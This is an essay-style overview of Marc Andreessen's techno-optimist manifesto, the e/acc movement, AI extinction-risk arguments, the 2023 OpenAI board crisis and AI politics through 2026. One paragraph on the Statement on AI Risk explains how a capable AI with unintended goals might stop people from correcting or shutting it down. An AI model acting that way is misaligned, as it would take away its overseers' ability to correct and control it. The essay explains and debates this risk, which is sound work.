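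In the Faster, Please! interview, Andreessen sounds much more moderate. He says that all new technologies bring risks, and he admires earlier generations for setting out to harness the good and deal with the bad. Trust and safety teams would say that dealing with the bad is their job. The AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus, who also calls himself a techno-optimist, made a similar point in a reply that Jones quotes, writing that long-run optimism "means working to recognize the risks, and working to address them", so that the promised benefits arrive. Sam Altman holds that companies cannot establish safety in a laboratory and have to learn from public use. That view favours early release, but learning from public use also requires staff who notice what goes wrong.

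Karpf thinks Andreessen has mistaken pragmatists for pessimists. Karpf had borrowed the term "technological pragmatism" from the media scholar James Carey eight months earlier, in *On technological optimism and technological pragmatism*. Technological pragmatists judge a technology by how it works, who controls it and what it changes, and they can be hopeful or gloomy about the answers. The description fits a fraud analyst, whose job depends on the product succeeding. Karpf suspects that Andreessen groups pragmatists with pessimists because they ask practical questions he can't answer.

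Farrell has another explanation, which a reader quoted in the comments on Karpf's reply to Smith. He thinks Andreessen wanted to split Silicon Valley and drive out the heretics, and that the angry response was part of the plan. The reader doubted this, and Andreessen says his aim is to encourage the 22-year-old who is deciding whether to start a company. But Farrell's theory would explain why Andreessen listed trust and safety, a department at most large internet companies, beside degrowth, which has few followers in the industry.

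## Effective accelerationism against AI safety

Andreessen's list of enemies starts with "existential risk", and his list of patron saints includes @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two anonymous accounts whose owners ridicule people who worry about such risk. Both owners helped found effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that advocates developing technology, especially AI, as fast as possible.

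Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022. He admits the announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a dig at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the best ways of helping others. Many effective altruists think AI could wipe out humanity. In a public audio discussion with Andreessen in March 2023, Jezos recalled that the founders had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety" (diyhpl.us, *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023).

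When Andreessen published the manifesto, the public did not know who Jezos was. In December 2023, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then co-founded Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware. Verdon, like Andreessen, therefore stood to gain from faster AI, though that does not make either of them wrong.

### Growth and thermodynamics

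*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, sets out the founders' reasoning. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", in which matter rearranges itself to capture energy from its surroundings. The founders infer that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). On this view, life spreads because more organisms use up energy faster, and intelligence speeds this up because a creature that notices patterns can find more resources. The founders call capitalism "a form of intelligence" because companies and states compete for resources as organisms do. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation to grow, leave Earth and use ever more energy.

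The physics does not support this conclusion. The founders cite a theorem associated with the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. Crooks compared a process with its reverse and showed that the more entropy the process produces, the less likely the reverse becomes. This explains why nobody sees ash turn back into wood, but it does not imply that the future that uses the most energy is the most likely one.

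Even if it did, people would still need a reason to want that future. In an online discussion, *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, one critic says the argument commits the naturalistic fallacy of treating whatever happens in nature as good, and complains that supporters reply only that fighting the universe is pointless. But if the outcome were certain, nobody would need a movement to bring it about. A reader of the founding text imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will nourish the soil.

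The founders have a better argument against regulation. They borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness within it. They argue that regulators slow adaptation by reducing variety, and know too little about a complex society to steer it well. Much progress does come from trial and error. When a start-up fails, its investors lose their money and others can learn from the mistake. But AI safety researchers worry most about an experiment that kills everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

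The founders also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some expect intelligence to move into machines to reach the stars. They see no need to worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because they think conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones. They give no evidence for this, and conscious machines could also be dangerous to people.

### Andreessen's version

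The founders acknowledge that Nick Land had already described capitalism as a form of intelligence. Land sees capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society, and he expects it to outlast humanity. Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but gives it nearly the opposite meaning, writing that the machine "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is.

Older accelerationists noticed that the new version was much milder. In *Effective Accelerationism*, the blogger XG (2023) was amused to see someone openly admit to a "centrist accelerationism" when Garry Tan wrote that he was a moderate Democrat and that e/acc was nonpartisan. But Karpf was alarmed that the manifesto recommends Land's work, because he regards Land as an anti-democratic fascist. Andreessen does not adopt Land's politics in the manifesto, but he does not warn readers about them.

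Andreessen was open about his sympathy for e/acc. He had put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, and the manifesto links to the two founders' accounts, as 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* pointed out. But while some of the founders look forward to intelligence that is no longer human, he writes that people will always be "the masters of technology". AI safety researchers doubt that this will hold for very capable AI, and he gives no argument for it.

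### "A form of murder"

Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Written out in full, his argument has three premises:

1. AI will prevent many deaths, for example from disease, car crashes and pandemics.
2. If people slow AI down, some of those deaths will happen after all.
3. Causing such a delay is morally equivalent to murder.

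There is a good case that AI can save lives, and if it can, a long delay to medical AI would probably mean that some people die who could have been saved. The comparison with murder is much weaker, because killing people is different from failing to save them. Most people blame someone who walks past a drowning swimmer, but they consider someone who holds a swimmer under water far worse.

Andreessen could reply that a government that restricts AI is stopping the lifeguard from going in, not just walking past. This is fair, since blocking a rescue is often worse than not attempting one. But a supervisor who holds a lifeguard back because the current might drown both the lifeguard and the swimmer is not a murderer, even if he has misjudged the current. Murder normally requires an intention to kill or something close to it, and a regulator who delays a drug for testing is trying to protect patients.

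The comparison would also make too many people murderers. Andreessen could save lives by spending his fortune on malaria nets, and he presumably does not consider himself a murderer for investing it in software. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in an essay that people have as strong a duty to save a distant child as one beside them. Singer's ideas helped inspire effective altruism, so Andreessen's argument relies on a demanding view of the duty to rescue that is much closer to his opponents' ethics than to his own.

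Even without the word "murder", Andreessen has a serious argument that deaths caused by delaying AI should count. But as Meyer objected, the deaths that AI itself might cause should count too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying AI by a year causes 1 million deaths in a world of 8 billion people. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 million divided by 8 billion, which is 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points.

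The threshold would not rise very far even if delay led to many more deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would break even at 0.75 percentage points.

The calculation leaves out a lot, most importantly whether delay makes AI safer. A year's delay might reduce the risk considerably, but only if researchers used it to learn how to control AI systems. Delay could even increase the risk if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on. The example also ignores the poverty and illness that AI might relieve, as well as disasters that would kill many people but not everyone. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction to a hundredth of a percentage point.

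It also leaves out future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that a civilisation that spread through space could support far more than 10<sup>23</sup> human lives, a figure quoted in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*. If 10<sup>23</sup> lives are at stake, a delay that causes 1 million deaths breaks even if it has one chance in 100,000 trillion of saving them. Almost any delay would pass that test, which is a good reason to distrust the test. The post's main objection is that Bostrom's original argument concerned a specific kind of risk. AI also complicates the matter because machines that replaced humanity might settle space themselves, which some e/acc founders would count as a success.

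### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signers wanted reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ray Kurzweil also signed it. Andreessen's manifesto names him as a patron saint of techno-optimism and puts existential risk first on its list of enemies.

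The sentence does not explain the danger. The usual argument is that developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals a system has learned. If a system was better than people at planning and persuasion and had different goals, it might prevent them from correcting it or switching it off. People could also deliberately use such a system to do enormous harm. Since nobody could undo an extinction, the signers want work on prevention to begin before the danger is certain.

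The statement does not mention slowing down. In an open letter two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had asked AI companies to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Executives could sign the May statement and keep building AI, and several did. Sceptics suspected them of advertising how powerful their products were, or of hoping for rules that would keep out competitors. Those motives are a reason to discount the executives' signatures, but less so Hinton's, since he had just left Google to speak freely about the risks.

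A list of signatures cannot establish how large the risk is. But the break-even point in the illustration is so low that delay is worth considering even if experts are not very worried. To reject delay on those numbers, an accelerationist has to be almost certain either that the risk is tiny or that slowing down would not reduce it. Nate Silver, who agreed with most of the manifesto, also disagreed with Andreessen about the risk to human survival. His position is consistent, because someone can trust markets to deal with ordinary mistakes and still make an exception for one that would kill everyone.

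The e/acc founders are less hostile to safety research than their jokes suggest. Jezos and bayeslord have both repeatedly said they support alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and bayeslord called it "valuable work", according to The New Atlantis. They object to letting fear guide development. If they are sincere, they disagree with safety researchers mainly about how likely a catastrophe is and who should have the power to stop a project.

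### Accelerationists and doomers

Accelerationists often dismiss their opponents as "doomers", who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, or "decels", who want to slow it down. The labels reached a much wider audience after 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week.

OpenAI's board gave almost no explanation for dismissing Sam Altman, and reporters explained it as a conflict between two camps. Two days after the dismissal, Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, acknowledged that nobody outside the company knew exactly why the board had acted. He still described a conflict between accelerationists and doomers that went back to OpenAI's founding, because a non-profit board controlled a business that was supposed to make money. Andreessen encouraged this reading by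 posting "E/acc!" and sharing a thread that blamed "doomer people". Jezos had replied to that thread that founders should make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly".

This account soon became standard. Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, noted that the media had presented the dismissal as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. In February 2024 The Independent still presented the dispute as "champions of progress" against "forces of doom and despair", though it was describing e/acc's own recruitment pitch.

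There was some evidence for this account. *What OpenAI shares with Scientology* (Farrell, 2023) quoted reports that two of the board members who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism and worried that he was moving too fast. But in March 2024, OpenAI announced that a law firm's review had attributed his removal to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety procedures. Neither source is neutral, since OpenAI commissioned the review and Toner was defending her own vote. But both suggest that the board's loss of trust in Altman mattered more than a general dispute about speed.

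The people involved do not fit the two camps well either. Altman, whom accelerationists treated as a hero that weekend, had signed the Statement on AI Risk six months earlier. Lichtenberg called Elon Musk the leader of the doomers, although Musk had started his own AI company that year.

Farrell thinks money explains more than the labels do. He called the crisis a fight between "God and Money", meaning a quasi-religious movement that feared AI and an ordinary desire for profit, and advised readers to bet on money. Altman's return proved him right about the winner. This also explains why one person can seem to belong to both camps, since Altman could sincerely fear AI and still need to sell it to pay for its development.

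In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a later essay for The Economist, Farrell described the two camps as sects of one religion. He traced both to a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years and that ordinary human history would then end. Kurzweil welcomed this prospect, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, warned of its dangers. Farrell complained that the quarrel crowds out practical questions. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, existential risk and AI's promise dominated the main event, and most other subjects ended up in a side programme called the "AI Fringe".

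The two sides do share an ancestry, which helps to explain why both sound so certain. That doesn't show that either is wrong, because an idea from science fiction can still be true. A reader made this objection in a comment on Farrell's first essay, pointing out that a catastrophe "only has to happen once". Farrell acknowledges that many people who work on AI risk recognise other problems too.

Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, is harsher. She sees both creeds as thin philosophical cover for greed and inflated egos, and argues that their followers can use them to justify almost anything they already wanted to do. She also thinks talk of superhuman AI distracts people from present harms, such as biased software and low pay for the workers who label data. Her suspicion fits Andreessen well, since he profits if AI companies grow, but it fits safety researchers less well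 when they ask for limits on the industry that employs many of them. White concedes that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly. She wrote in 2023, and AI's progress since then has made superhuman systems much harder to dismiss as a distraction.

White insists that the AI debate has far more than two sides, and that most people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists. Rao (2023), in *The War of Incredulous Stares*, counted six sides and called the OpenAI affair an early skirmish in a religious war between them. Karpf's point that technology has a direction as well as a speed also applies here. He wants far more public spending on scientific research, which accelerationists should welcome, but he also wants regulators to examine existential risk, though he considers it unlikely.

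Karpf's view describes most AI policy better than the two-camp story does, but speed still matters. If researchers need ten years to learn how to control a very capable system, and companies can build one in five, making it for hospitals instead of armies will not remove the danger. The two camps' labels are useful for that dispute about speed but misleading when reporters apply them to everyone who has an opinion about AI.

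### The dispute in 2026

Andreessen already had influence in Washington when he wrote the manifesto. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, listened to him and would have him as a star guest at a forum on AI the following week. In July 2024, Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump for president. After winning, Trump made the investor David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. During the OpenAI crisis, Sacks had called for founders and investors to replace the company's board. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety.

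404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* judged the accelerationists' bet on Trump a failure. This overstates the case for AI policy, where Trump removed rules that Andreessen disliked, but is more convincing for technology in general, since tariffs make equipment more expensive and cuts to research funding slow science. Andreessen's firm has also spent directly on elections. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

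These alliances have made e/acc look less nonpartisan than Tan claimed. E/acc's followers had split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll cited by The New Atlantis, but Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* now treats "tech accelerationists" as a faction of the American right, at odds with religious and social conservatives. Criticism on other grounds has continued, and in May 2025 Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* accused the movement of sacrificing human dignity to a future it presents as inevitable. Because e/acc is mostly a set of slogans and online accounts, it is hard to tell how much of this influence belongs to the movement and how much to the wealthy investors who adopted its name.

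By late 2026 the two sides agreed in criticising Anthropic. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety released a statement whose signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI was neglecting the dangers of AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the Center's 2023 statement. The new signers object that Anthropic warns against AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

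The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center counted more than 1,000 signers within a week. The two groups probably want different things. A safety researcher who thinks Anthropic ignores its own warnings would like it to slow down, while an accelerationist might prefer that it stop issuing warnings.
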